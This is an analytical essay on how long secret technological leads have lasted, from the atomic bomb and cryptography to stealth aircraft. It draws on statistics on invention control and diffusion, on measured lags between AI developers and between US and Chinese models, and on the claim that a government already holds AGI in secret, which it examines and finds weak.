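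The belief in a missile gap had some factual basis, since the Soviet Union had flown the first intercontinental ballistic missile. But experts wrongly assumed that the first country to test a weapon would also be the first to have it in large numbers.

Governments have also made the opposite mistake of underestimating a rival. American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb varied widely, and the 1949 test came much earlier than most officials expected. Some fears about a rival are therefore justified, but the sincere belief of well-informed people, even those with access to secret intelligence, can be poor evidence that a hidden lead exists.

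### What made some leads longer

The table shows the three durations for each technology. The figures for cryptography end at the first open publication, because nobody knows what other governments had found in secret.

| Technology | Existence stayed secret | First holder had it alone | Rival had one as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dreadnought* battleship | Not secret | 3 years | 3 years |
| Atomic bomb | 3 weeks after the test | 4 years | 4 years |
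| Hydrogen bomb | Not secret as a project | 9 months | 3 years |
| Satellite | Not secret | 4 months | 4 months |
| Intercontinental missile (first flight) | A few days | 15 months | 15 months |
| Public-key encryption (Cocks's method) | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 16 years | 16 years (IBM and the NSA) | 16 years |
| Stealth aircraft | 7 years | Over 30 years | Not by 2019 |

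The stealth row starts with the F-117, which first flew in 1981 and which the US government kept secret until 1988. China's J-20 entered service in 2017. American stealth aircraft kept most of their advantage long after their existence became public, so secrecy about their existence explains only a small part of that lead.

A large physical footprint makes a project harder to hide, but it also makes the lead last longer, because a rival has to build everything too. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists processing plants, enriched uranium or plutonium, and a place to test among the things a country needs for a bomb. Britain had the best theory of the bomb in 1941, but it could not spare the resources to build one during the war and did not test one until 1952. Cocks's discovery had no physical footprint, so no satellite or spy plane could have found it, but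 nothing stopped three academics at MIT from repeating it.

A project's footprint can also shrink as technology improves. The Manhattan Project spent about 60% of its budget on separating two kinds of uranium. Engineers in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all tried centrifuges for this and given up. After the war, small teams made them work with fairly minor changes, and centrifuges turned out to be about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. The wartime plants were so large partly because nobody had yet thought of these changes, and it would have been a mistake to treat their size as the minimum that a bomb required.

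Secrecy seems to depend less on how many people work on a project than on how many understand it. Half a million people worked on the American bomb without the public finding out, and most of them did not know what they were making. The damaging leaks came from a handful of people with access to the designs, such as Fuchs. Ord estimates that key ideas reached the Soviet Union between two months and two years after each breakthrough, despite wartime security and the laboratory's remote location. The spies rarely acted for money, and many believed they were helping the world. IBM and the NSA, by contrast, had to trust only a small group to keep their secret for 16 years.

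Open science shortens leads because outsiders may be close to the same discovery. Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction was safe only until scientists learned that uranium atoms could split, which immediately made it obvious to several people. The holder of a secret may not know which missing piece others are about to find, so it is very hard for the holder to predict how long the secret will last.

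By contrast, dependence on experience lengthens a lead, and it was the main reason the American lead in stealth lasted as long as it did. It protects a leader even from a rival that has stolen all the documents, but only while the leader's own engineers keep practising. The protection is weaker when rivals don't need to equal the leader's product. If a much cruder version would do, as with the first atomic bombs, they need less of the leader's experience.

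The holder's incentives also matter. In a contribution to KatjaGrace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that a small group with a new technology will usually sell or lease it, because a technology is more useful when more people use it. If the group keeps it to itself, the rest of the world, which can do far more research, will probably overtake it. He makes a partial exception for war, when sharing may strengthen an enemy. Most of the cases here are weapons or codes, so their holders had unusually good reasons not to share.

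### The secrets missing from the record

All these cases are known because somebody eventually disclosed them. A historian listing secret technological leads in 1996 would have left out GCHQ's public-key cryptography, which GCHQ had not yet disclosed, and would have credited Diffie and Hellman with being first. Nobody can say how many similar discoveries are still secret.

A sample that includes only secrets that have ended makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Suppose that governments made 20 secret discoveries in 1990, and that ten stayed secret for five years and ten for 50. A historian in 2026 would know only about the first ten and would conclude that such secrets last five years, although the average is 27.5. Leads that have not ended cause a similar problem, because their full length is unknown. When Gilli and Gilli measured the American lead over China in stealth fighters,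 starting from the F-22, it had lasted 14 years and was still continuing.

Fame distorts the sample in the other direction, toward long leads. People write books about the atomic bomb because the monopoly was dramatic and lasted for years, while hardly anyone remembers which of three physicists was a few days ahead in seeing that a chain reaction was possible. Lists like Bostrom's also omit the many commercial inventions that competitors matched within months, so statistics on ordinary inventions are a better guide to what usually happens.

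Nobody knows how many secrets are missing from the record, so the net effect of the two distortions cannot be calculated. Nor does the gap prove that there are many long-lived secrets. The cases establish that a small group can keep an important discovery to itself for 16 years, and that a project employing over 100,000 people could not keep its designs from a determined rival for four. They do not establish what share of discoveries stay hidden.

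## Statistics on who controls inventions and how fast they spread

Some of the available statistics on inventions measure control, meaning who made the decisions when an invention first worked, and others measure spread, meaning how long other people took to hear of it, make it or use it. These are separate questions, because a government could control a technology completely and still lose its lead within months, while a private inventor could have no competitor for decades.

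### How often the US government was in control

Bill Anderson-Samways, who studies AI policy, collected important innovations from 1886 to 2023 that might resemble AGI in some way. They are of three kinds:

- general-purpose technologies, which start out crude and end up with many uses across the economy
- ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build, and did
- major dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and military or otherwise harmful uses

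Another researcher used this list to estimate a base rate for the US government controlling the first AGI. A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases. "Control" means being able to make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying the technology just before it first succeeds. Regulation alone doesn't count, but a joint project with companies or other countries does if the government can make at least half of those decisions. Some innovations count as fractions because several organisations developed them in different ways, such as the electronic computer, which counts as one third under government control.

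By this count, the US government controlled 7.7 of 27.5 innovations, or 28%. If the cases were a simple random sample from a large pool of similar innovations, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 15% to 47%. The table gives 95% intervals for each subgroup, also calculated with Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples.

| Innovations | Total | Under US government control | Share | 95% interval |
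|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% | 15–47% |
| During the world wars and the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% | 16–59% |
| In peacetime | 12 | 2.3 | 19% | 6–48% |
| Billion-dollar projects | 8 | 3 | 38% | 14–69% |
| Cheaper projects | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% | 10–46% |

A project belongs in the billion-dollar group if the same share of today's American economy would come to more than $1 billion.

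The intervals overlap so much that the data can't establish either difference, though both are in the direction one would expect, since governments spend heavily on technology when they feel threatened and few others can afford the largest projects. Reclassifying just one of the eight expensive projects would change the share by 12.5 percentage points. The comparison of war and peace is also roughly a comparison of the period from 1914 to the end of the Cold War with all other years, so something else about that period might explain the gap.

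The researcher tried adjusting the base rate to fit AGI better. Because frontier AI is expensive, one adjustment counts each expensive project three times, which gives (3 × 3 + 4.7) ÷ (3 × 8 + 19.5), or 31%. Another assumes ten years of cold war between the United States and China and gives about 30%. The starting figure could be wrong by 15 percentage points or more, so these adjustments hardly matter.

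Controlling a technology is also different from being able to build it. Contractors completed about 22% of the innovations that the US government controlled. In those cases, the government decided what happened to a technology that the contractors knew how to make.

### Disputes about the list

The 28% depends on judgements about who was in control, and a reader challenged two of them. One was the aeroplane's score of zero, given that Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman worked for the government during the Second World War. The researcher replied that the score refers to the Wright brothers, who had no government affiliation when they invented it. The reader answered that by this logic AI won't be under government control either, because Warren McCulloch, Walter Pitts and Frank Rosenblatt invented neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, with minimal government involvement.

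That is a good objection to the whole list, which isn't consistent about what counts as the invention. A scientific breakthrough may come long before the first full version of a technology, which may come long before anyone can produce it at scale. The researcher admits this, but thinks a mixture of stages is reasonable because nobody knows which step will be crucial for AGI. It could be a scientific discovery, a huge increase in scale or a new combination of existing technologies. Ideally, the researcher adds, someone would score government control at every stage of each technology and give more weight to the stages likely to matter for AGI.

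The Wright brothers do seem the right comparison for the narrower question of who has the first working AGI, because they had the first working aeroplane.

The human genome also scores zero, which is harder to defend because, as the reader points out, the US government started the Human Genome Project, paid for most of it and directed it. The researcher replied only that the scores are approximate and that Anderson-Samways gives his reasons for each. If both the aeroplane and the genome counted as government-controlled, the total would rise to 9.7 of 27.5, or 35%.

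The choice of entries looks somewhat arbitrary too. "Nanotechnology" is a whole field, while another entry is a single technique for extending the range of hosts a virus can infect. The list includes the Standard Model of particle physics but not relativity or quantum mechanics, and it leaves out the gene-editing method CRISPR. The researcher attributes most of the omissions to lack of time. The interval of 15% to 47% accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, not for these problems, so the real uncertainty is larger.

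### A different list, a different answer

In *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney went back to the question with 35 innovations, all developed in the United States. They counted a project as government-led if the government both decided when development would start and stop and acquired the finished product. The share of government-led projects varied widely between groups:

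| Group | Led by the US government |
|---|---|
| Projects costing over 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Past AI systems | 23% |

Most of these figures are far above 28%, but they don't contradict it. The earlier list includes the automobile and other inventions from abroad, which the US government had little chance of controlling. Anderson-Samways and Delaney left out anything that wasn't purely American, including the Human Genome Project, so their figures apply only if AGI comes from an American project.

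The range is a more serious problem, because AGI could belong to all five groups at once. Someone who thinks of it mainly as a megaproject would start from 78%, and someone who thinks of it as the next AI model would start from 23%. Anderson-Samways and Delaney built a tool that combines the groups. Weighting them equally gives 59%, with a wide 90% interval from 21% to 88%.

Among past inventions, AI systems are the most similar to AGI in subject matter, and private companies still build the frontier models as of 2026. But much early AI research was cheap, and a government has less reason to take over a cheap project than one that costs billions of dollars.

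Anderson-Samways and Delaney then held a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They asked about the first AI system that makes AI research ten times as fast, assuming that someone in the United States develops it by 2035. The participants' average estimate of the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire it was 34%, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. The most likely form of project, at 14%, was a group of laboratories coordinated by the government. Participants thought competition with China might push the government into such a project, but that AI might advance too quickly, and with too little drama, for the government to act in time.

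The participants saw the historical shares halfway through the workshop, but their final estimates stayed very close to their first ones. Perhaps they had already taken the history into account or thought it a weak guide. Either way, their average of 34% is well below the tool's 59%, so they must have thought that something about AI makes government leadership less likely than it was for most of these technologies.

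All these figures are about who would control the first advanced system if somebody builds one. They provide no evidence about whether an AGI already exists. Government control also isn't the same as secrecy, since a government can run a project openly and a company can hide one.

### How soon rivals hear about a project

The economist Edwin Mansfield seems to have made the first systematic attempt to measure how fast technological information reaches rival firms. His 1985 paper used data from 100 American firms. *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021) describes them as a random sample of firms that did a lot of research in 13 major manufacturing industries. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year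 of its development.

These are averages from firms' own reports, and a firm may not know when a rival found out. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen used similar questions from a 2014 survey of businesses in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. In trial interviews, managers could easily say whether information had leaked but had trouble saying how quickly, even roughly. The study therefore mainly analyzes whether leaks happened, not when. Mansfield's firms may have found the question just as hard, so his 12 to 18 months is better taken as a rough estimate of a year or two.

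The word "leak" may also be misleading, because Fadeev presents evidence that firms have a good deal of control over what they know and choose to share it with a limited set of suppliers and customers. If so, information doesn't reach everyone at the same speed. A company that works closely with the inventor might learn a great deal, while a competitor without that connection learns only that the project exists.

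### From knowing about a product to making one

A rival that knows how a product works still has to develop its own. In 1981, Mansfield and his colleagues studied this development using 48 new products from large firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. They compared the money and time the innovator had spent with what a legal imitator spent from the start of its own research to its first sale. An imitator had already appeared for 34 of the products, and the innovator estimated an imitator's cost and time for the other 14.

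Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitation took on average about 70% as long as the original innovation and cost about 65% as much. But for about half of the products, imitation took either less than 40% as long as the innovation or longer than it. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the innovation, often because the innovator had specialised experience that no patent disclosed. The same kind of know-how protected American stealth aircraft.

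Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. Firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by only 11%, though by about 30% for prescription drugs, which are easy to copy once a chemist has worked out what is in them. A patent would have made two of the unpatented products cheaper to copy, because it would have required publishing secret information.

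Early news of a project can therefore greatly shorten a firm's lead. Suppose a firm takes five years to develop a product and a rival needs 70% as long, or three and a half years. If the rival starts when the product goes on sale, the firm has the market to itself for three and a half years. If the rival instead hears about the project after 18 months and starts then, both finish at the same time. The second case is too optimistic, because the rival would have no finished product to study and might not believe the project would succeed.

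Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured how long 46 major new products in the American economy were sold before other firms began to enter the market. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

That fall is so large that the long monopolies of the early twentieth century are a poor guide to later ones. But the 3.4-year average is four decades old and comes from a small sample, since only some of the 46 products date from those last 20 years. It starts when the product goes on sale, so it leaves out any time when the inventor had a working version that nobody could buy. It ends when competitors enter, even if their products are worse. And a firm may be able to make a product long before it decides to sell one, for example because the market is small or the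 first seller's brand is too well known.

### From invention to widespread use

The longest delays come from research on whole countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Their 2008 draft gave 47 years, so their revisions changed the estimate little.

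Comin and Hobijn mostly had to infer when a technology reached a country, using curves that show how much the country used it over time. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), which extends their method to 25 technologies, explains that these curves have much the same shape in every country but sit in different positions. If one country's curve looks like another's moved 20 years to the right, the technology probably arrived there 20 years later. If the curve is lower instead, the technology arrived but people use it less.

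An average over countries tells us very little about how soon the first rival catches up. If a technology reaches five countries 2, 10, 40, 70 and 103 years after its invention, the average lag is 45 years, but the inventor's lead over the first of them could have ended after two. A country can also adopt a technology without being able to make it, for example by importing telephones for decades before it has a telephone factory.

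Newer technologies have spread faster than older ones. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, adds recent information technology and renewable energy to the data, which cover 31 technologies and 139 countries. The average adoption lag is 41 years, and lags have shortened over time. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find that countries that use less of a technology typically close the gap with those that use more at 4% a year, which halves it in about 17 years. Catch-up has been three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

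Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also found that the same countries tend to rank high for nearly every technology. So it may be easier to predict which countries will use AGI most than how soon the rest will follow.

### Why the figures range from months to decades

The estimates differ so much mainly because they measure different events.

| What spreads | Start of the delay | End of the delay | Average |
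|---|---|---|---|
| News of a project | A firm decides to develop something | Rivals know of the decision | 12–18 months |
| Technical details | The firm has developed it | Rivals know how it works | About a year |
| Production | The product goes on sale | Competitors enter the market | 3.4 years (1967–86) |
| Use | Someone invents the technology | It reaches a typical country | 45 years |

The rows can't be combined into a history of one invention, because they come from different samples and the delays overlap. A competitor may begin research before the first product is finished, and a country may import a product before a second firm makes it.

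The spread of production is the kind relevant to who can build AGI. The data suggest that a developer selling an AGI would have competitors within a few years at most, though the cases vary widely. But most of the imitators in the studies by Mansfield and by Agarwal and Gort could buy the product and take it apart. A customer who uses an AI model through a service can study its answers but not its weights, which might make copying slower. News of a project matters less directly, because learning that a rival is close to AGI gives other developers a reason to try harder but doesn't give them the chips or the skill.

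The 45-year figure is relevant only to who uses AGI, and it is almost certainly too long even for that. A country can't use railways until someone has laid track there, whereas anyone with a suitable device and an internet connection can use a chatbot as soon as the provider allows it. But developing economies use the technologies in *How do new technologies diffuse* only about half as intensively as advanced economies do, even though many of those technologies arrived long ago. If AGI follows that pattern, people in nearly every country could have access to it within months of its release, yet it could still do most of its work for people in the few countries that usually adopt new technology first.

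## How fast AI capabilities have passed between developers

Other developers have usually matched new AI capabilities a few weeks to two years later, even though they can't take apart a model that its owner sells only as a service. The best-documented early case is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in May 2020.

### How GPT-3 spread

Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, traced the spread of GPT-3 and similar models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Nobody shared the weights of a model as good as GPT-3 until May 2022, 23 months after its publication, when Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate replica. Researchers still had to ask Meta for the weights, and in November 2022 Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could yet freely download a model clearly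 better than GPT-3.

Cottier estimates that OpenAI held GPT-3 back for four months before publishing it, and that DeepMind held Gopher back for nine, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. The Gopher paper came out in December 2021, so for about a year the public did not know that DeepMind had overtaken GPT-3. Comparing publication dates would put DeepMind's lag at 18 months instead of seven.

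Cottier distinguishes four routes by which a developer can get what another already has:

- open publication, when the original developer makes a model, its code or its data public
- replication, when someone trains a new model with the same design and gets within 2% of the original's test scores
- incremental research, when someone changes an existing method slightly and gets a model that is as good or better
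- multiple discovery, when two developers have the same idea independently

Cottier left out theft and leaks by staff, which seemed to have played no part by then. Before OPT-175B, developers got models like GPT-3 mainly through incremental research, which produced nine of them. Multiple discovery mattered little. He guesses that if OpenAI had kept its papers secret, someone else would have taken another six months to discover either what GPT-3 could do or the regularities that had led OpenAI to build it. His 90% interval runs from one month to 18 months.

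The main obstacle for most would-be rivals was compute, the computing power used to develop a model. In a typical project, compute cost about 16 times as much as staff salaries. The table shows Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 and its replica.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million | $6 million |
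| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The final training run cost one-seventh as much two years later, largely because newer chips were up to six times as efficient. Meta could also use software and methods that others had published in the meantime.

Lack of expertise was the next biggest obstacle, but money could partly make up for it. Cottier estimated that a developer with $2 million for compute would have needed the talent and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories to replicate GPT-3. With $10 million, it would have had room for more mistakes and needed only about four people with a combined two years of relevant experience.

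Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data. According to Cottier, they lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 would be so useful, and that making them larger would improve them so predictably. Similarly, the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that it would work. OpenAI revealed its insight by publishing, so no developer can get a lead from it again. A new method could still give its inventor a similar lead, at least until rivals learned that it worked.

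### Open models and the frontier

Cottier had to reconstruct the lag for GPT-3 from case studies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now measures lags with an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been three months behind the frontier on average since January 2023. For the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI puts the lag at four months. It calculates the lag as follows:

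1. For each day, find the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
2. Find the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that one.
3. Count the days between the two dates, and average the results over the whole period.

The result depends heavily on what "significantly better" means. Epoch AI repeatedly draws a random sample from its benchmark results and recalculates every model's score. If the open model beats the older one in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up, even though it is probably somewhat worse. If catching up instead required a higher score on the full data, the lag would be six months.

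Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how the two rules differ. It scored 151.6 on its release on 20 April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old, had scored 153.5. Kimi was more than five months behind by the stricter rule, but it could count as level with Gemini by the looser one, because each score is uncertain by several points.

The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months is therefore close to the shortest lag that Epoch AI's data support.

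Epoch AI gives two more reasons why its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers work harder at raising public scores. The index also leaves out frontier models that companies have not released. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that some test results may make the gap look larger than it is, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may be worse than the originals.

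All these lags measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level, not how long the follower will need to reach the current frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index. In June, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a GPT model released 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't show when an open model would reach 60.

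How long followers take to match a new capability has varied a lot. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. But the first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, arrived only four months after OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, although it did not fully catch up.

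Even R1's success may have been narrower than it looked. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think this has changed with more recent open models, which can do many of the programming jobs that customers pay Anthropic for.

### China and the United States

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so China's lag overlaps with the lag of open models. Epoch AI finds that every model at the top of its index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Meta and other American companies have also released open models, which is probably one reason open models have been closer to the frontier than Chinese models.

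The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, uses a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI works out difficulty and ability from which models solve which tasks. It can then find the American model closest in ability to a Chinese model and count the months between their releases.

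In May 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but lost to it by 44% to 60% on a private programming test written by CAISI. The eight-month figure is more credible because CAISI committed to its tests in advance, while a company has an obvious reason to publish flattering results.

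The lag had apparently shortened by July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model, released in June, about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, which makes the lag six months.

A week later Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites and apps, in tests by the evaluation company Arena. The headline went too far, because American models still led in tests of cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, while the best American models got to between 28 and 29. In 41 tasks that called for programs to exploit weaknesses in Chrome, the best American models achieved the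 most serious kind of break-in on about 20, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

A Chinese model can therefore be level with the frontier in one skill and well behind in another. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published shortly before the institute tested Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on short tasks and a model seven months older on long simulated attacks. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. AISI warns that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from these results. The results also don't predict whether open models will soon repeat the unusually large jumps in cyber skill that two American models made in April.

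The lag is no shorter in the newest figures. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model in October, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. In September, open models were about seven months behind at using photographs to work out how to assemble IKEA furniture. None of these figures comes from a broad comparison of American and Chinese models made since July, so the lag in general ability may have changed again.

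### Rivals at the frontier

If one American company reached AGI, the first to follow would probably be another American company, and the lags between American companies have been much shorter. Scores published by Epoch AI show how closely Google and OpenAI followed each other last winter. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 153.7 just over three weeks later. Google reached 156.6 on 19 February 2026, and OpenAI reached 157.7 two weeks after that. Anthropic's best model that February scored 155.3.

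These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so it is more accurate to call the three companies level than to name a winner each month. But the dates are only release dates. As Gopher shows, a developer can have a better model for a year before the public hears of it, and a company may also launch early in response to a rival's announcement. The scores therefore show that the companies' public models were weeks apart, but not how far apart their best internal models were.

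### Learning from another model's answers

Followers stay close partly because they can learn from the leader's own product. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains its own model on them. The developer only needs to be able to use the strong model, not to have its weights.

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considers whether distillation and other shortcuts can make up for having a tenth of the frontier companies' compute, as many Chinese developers roughly do. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Ho calls the evidence patchy, but guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several times over, though probably not tenfold.

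A small model with 7 billion weights, trained on the answers of DeepSeek-R1, scored 92.8% on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3%. On graduate-level science questions it scored only 49.1%, against R1's 71.5%. A developer that copies another's model can therefore make the copy look nearly equal or clearly inferior, depending on the test it chooses.

Distillation does not require an enormous number of answers. People have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model produces. Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, has accused all three of training on Claude's answers. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, but the estimate doesn't show how much the answers improved MiniMax's models.

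The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at cyberattacks. That would make sense if the American models' safeguards blocked the answers Kimi needed to learn from. But Moonshot may have put less effort into training Kimi for such attacks, which would look the same to outsiders.

Distillation also has limits as a way of catching up. Ho points out that reasoning well in many situations takes training by trial and error, for which a developer needs its own compute and practice tasks. A follower also can't distil a model it can't use, so rivals could distil an AGI if its developer sold access to it, but not if the developer kept it to itself.

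### How likely is it that a rival has caught up?

A simple model turns these lags into probabilities. Suppose a rival's lag has a median of four months and follows an exponential distribution, which means that a rival still behind always has the same chance of catching up in the next month, however long it has been trying. The chance that it has caught up after *t* months is:

P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/4)

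The chance that a rival has caught up after six months is 1 − 2^(−1.5), or about 65%. If there are three such rivals and their lags are independent, the chance that all three are still behind is 0.354³, or about 4%, so the chance that at least one has caught up is about 96%.

| Months since the leader got there | One particular rival has caught up | At least one of three has |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 65% |
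| 4 | 50% | 88% |
| 6 | 65% | 96% |
| 12 | 88% | 99.8% |

The right-hand column is probably too high, because the lags of real rivals are not independent. Rivals read the same papers, buy chips from the same few suppliers and may be missing the same idea. Suppose the leader's advance is equally likely to be easy to copy, with a median lag of four months for each rival, or hard to copy, with a median lag of 12. After six months, the probability that at least one of the three has caught up is 96% in the easy case and 65% in the hard one, for an average of only 80%. Counting more rivals would raise that average less than it would if their lags were independent, because an advance that is hard for one rival to copy is hard for all of them.

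The median of four months is also questionable. Epoch AI's four-month figure is the average lag of whichever open model was best on each day, so it already reflects the fastest of many developers. Treating it as each developer's typical lag and then picking the fastest of three counts that advantage twice, which makes the estimated lag too short. But rivals such as Google and OpenAI have often been much less than four months apart.

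An exponential distribution also gives a rival a 16% chance of catching up in the first month, which is hard to believe if the rival has to start from scratch. Ho supposes that a new training run takes about three months, even for a developer that knows exactly what to do. If nobody can catch up in less than three months and the rest of the lag is exponential, one rival's chance of catching up within six months rises from 65% to 88%, even with the same four-month median. A rival that was already working on the same idea could finish in less than three months.

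### Why future lags may be shorter or longer

The calculation assumes that lags will stay roughly as they are, but AISI has seen them shorten. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data in which the gap between open and closed models narrowed over two years to four to eight months. Falling costs are one likely cause. If every follower could repeat last year's training run for a fraction of its original price, as Meta did with GPT-3, many more companies could afford to be a year or two behind. But falling costs help followers reach a fixed level of ability, while the frontier keeps advancing and getting more expensive.

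Knowing that something works also helps other developers reproduce it. Ho mentions that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Researchers who change employers can also bring know-how that published papers leave out. However, researchers also move towards the leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living, so staff moves probably shorten the lags among well-funded American companies more than they shorten China's.

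Rising compute needs are the clearest reason to expect longer lags. Frontier companies are building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars, while export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Ho thinks the gap between the United States and China is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but he is less sure about later years, because China may smuggle or rent chips or learn to make better ones. Tang Jie, the head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has said that the gap may be widening. Compute is less of a dividing factor among the leading American companies, since they are all building on a similar scale.

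Companies can also lengthen a lag by withholding their best models, as some did in 2026. Rivals then cannot distil those models and may not know what to aim for. The lags that Epoch AI and CAISI measure come from a period when developers sold access to most of their best models, so they are a better guide to how fast rivals would match an AGI sold to the public than to how fast they would match one kept in a laboratory.

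AI-assisted research could change the lag between developers more than any other factor. Suppose a rival is four months behind and both companies advance at the same speed until AI doubles the speed of the leader's research but not the rival's. A year later, the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the rival one year's worth. The rival is then where the leader was eight months earlier, so its lag has doubled, but it would need 16 months at its own pace to reach the leader's current level. The gap would grow much less if the rival could rent a similar model or build one a few months later, because its research would also speed up.

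## Whether someone could already hold AGI in secret

A developer that kept its best model for its own research could pull further ahead while outsiders saw only its older products. Some people think this has already happened, usually with a government as the owner. In *The Hidden AGI*, Budwell (2025) told investors that the internet, GPS and basic computing all began in military or government research, and that such technology typically takes five to ten years to reach civilians. He concluded that public chatbots are probably scaled-down versions of an AGI that already exists in classified settings.

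The article shows that people make this claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true. Budwell names no programme and gives no source for the five to ten years. Partway through, he changes his account of who owns the AGI, from the military to the private sector. The rest of his case is mostly optimistic remarks by executives and the high share prices of companies such as Palantir, Nvidia and IonQ. He discloses that he owns shares in all three.

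A more careful version of the argument does without a fixed delay:

1. Governments have kept important technologies secret for years.
2. AGI would be worth more to an army or an intelligence agency than most of those technologies, so some government has probably tried to build it.
3. A secret programme can read everything that others publish and need not publish anything itself, so it should always be at least slightly ahead.
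4. Public systems are now so close to AGI that a slight lead is enough.

### Where the argument breaks down

Governments have kept such secrets, but two of Budwell's examples were not among them. The engineers who built the internet's military forerunner published their work, and the US government offered civilians free use of GPS in 1983, years before the system was complete. Early computing is a better example. Britain kept Colossus, its wartime codebreaking computer, secret for about 30 years, but its lead was much shorter, as it was with GCHQ's encryption. The United States showed ENIAC to the press in February 1946, only two years after Colossus came into use.

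The best precedent for a long lead is a method of attacking ciphers that IBM and the NSA kept secret for 16 years. Few outsiders were working on that problem, whereas thousands of people outside government work on AI.

A government that wants AGI today may not have wanted it early enough to have built it by now. According to Cottier, Google lacked the insight before GPT-3 that such a model would be so useful. An agency that is years ahead now would have needed that insight sooner than Google did, and would have had to persuade officials to fund the work before any public result showed that the approach worked.

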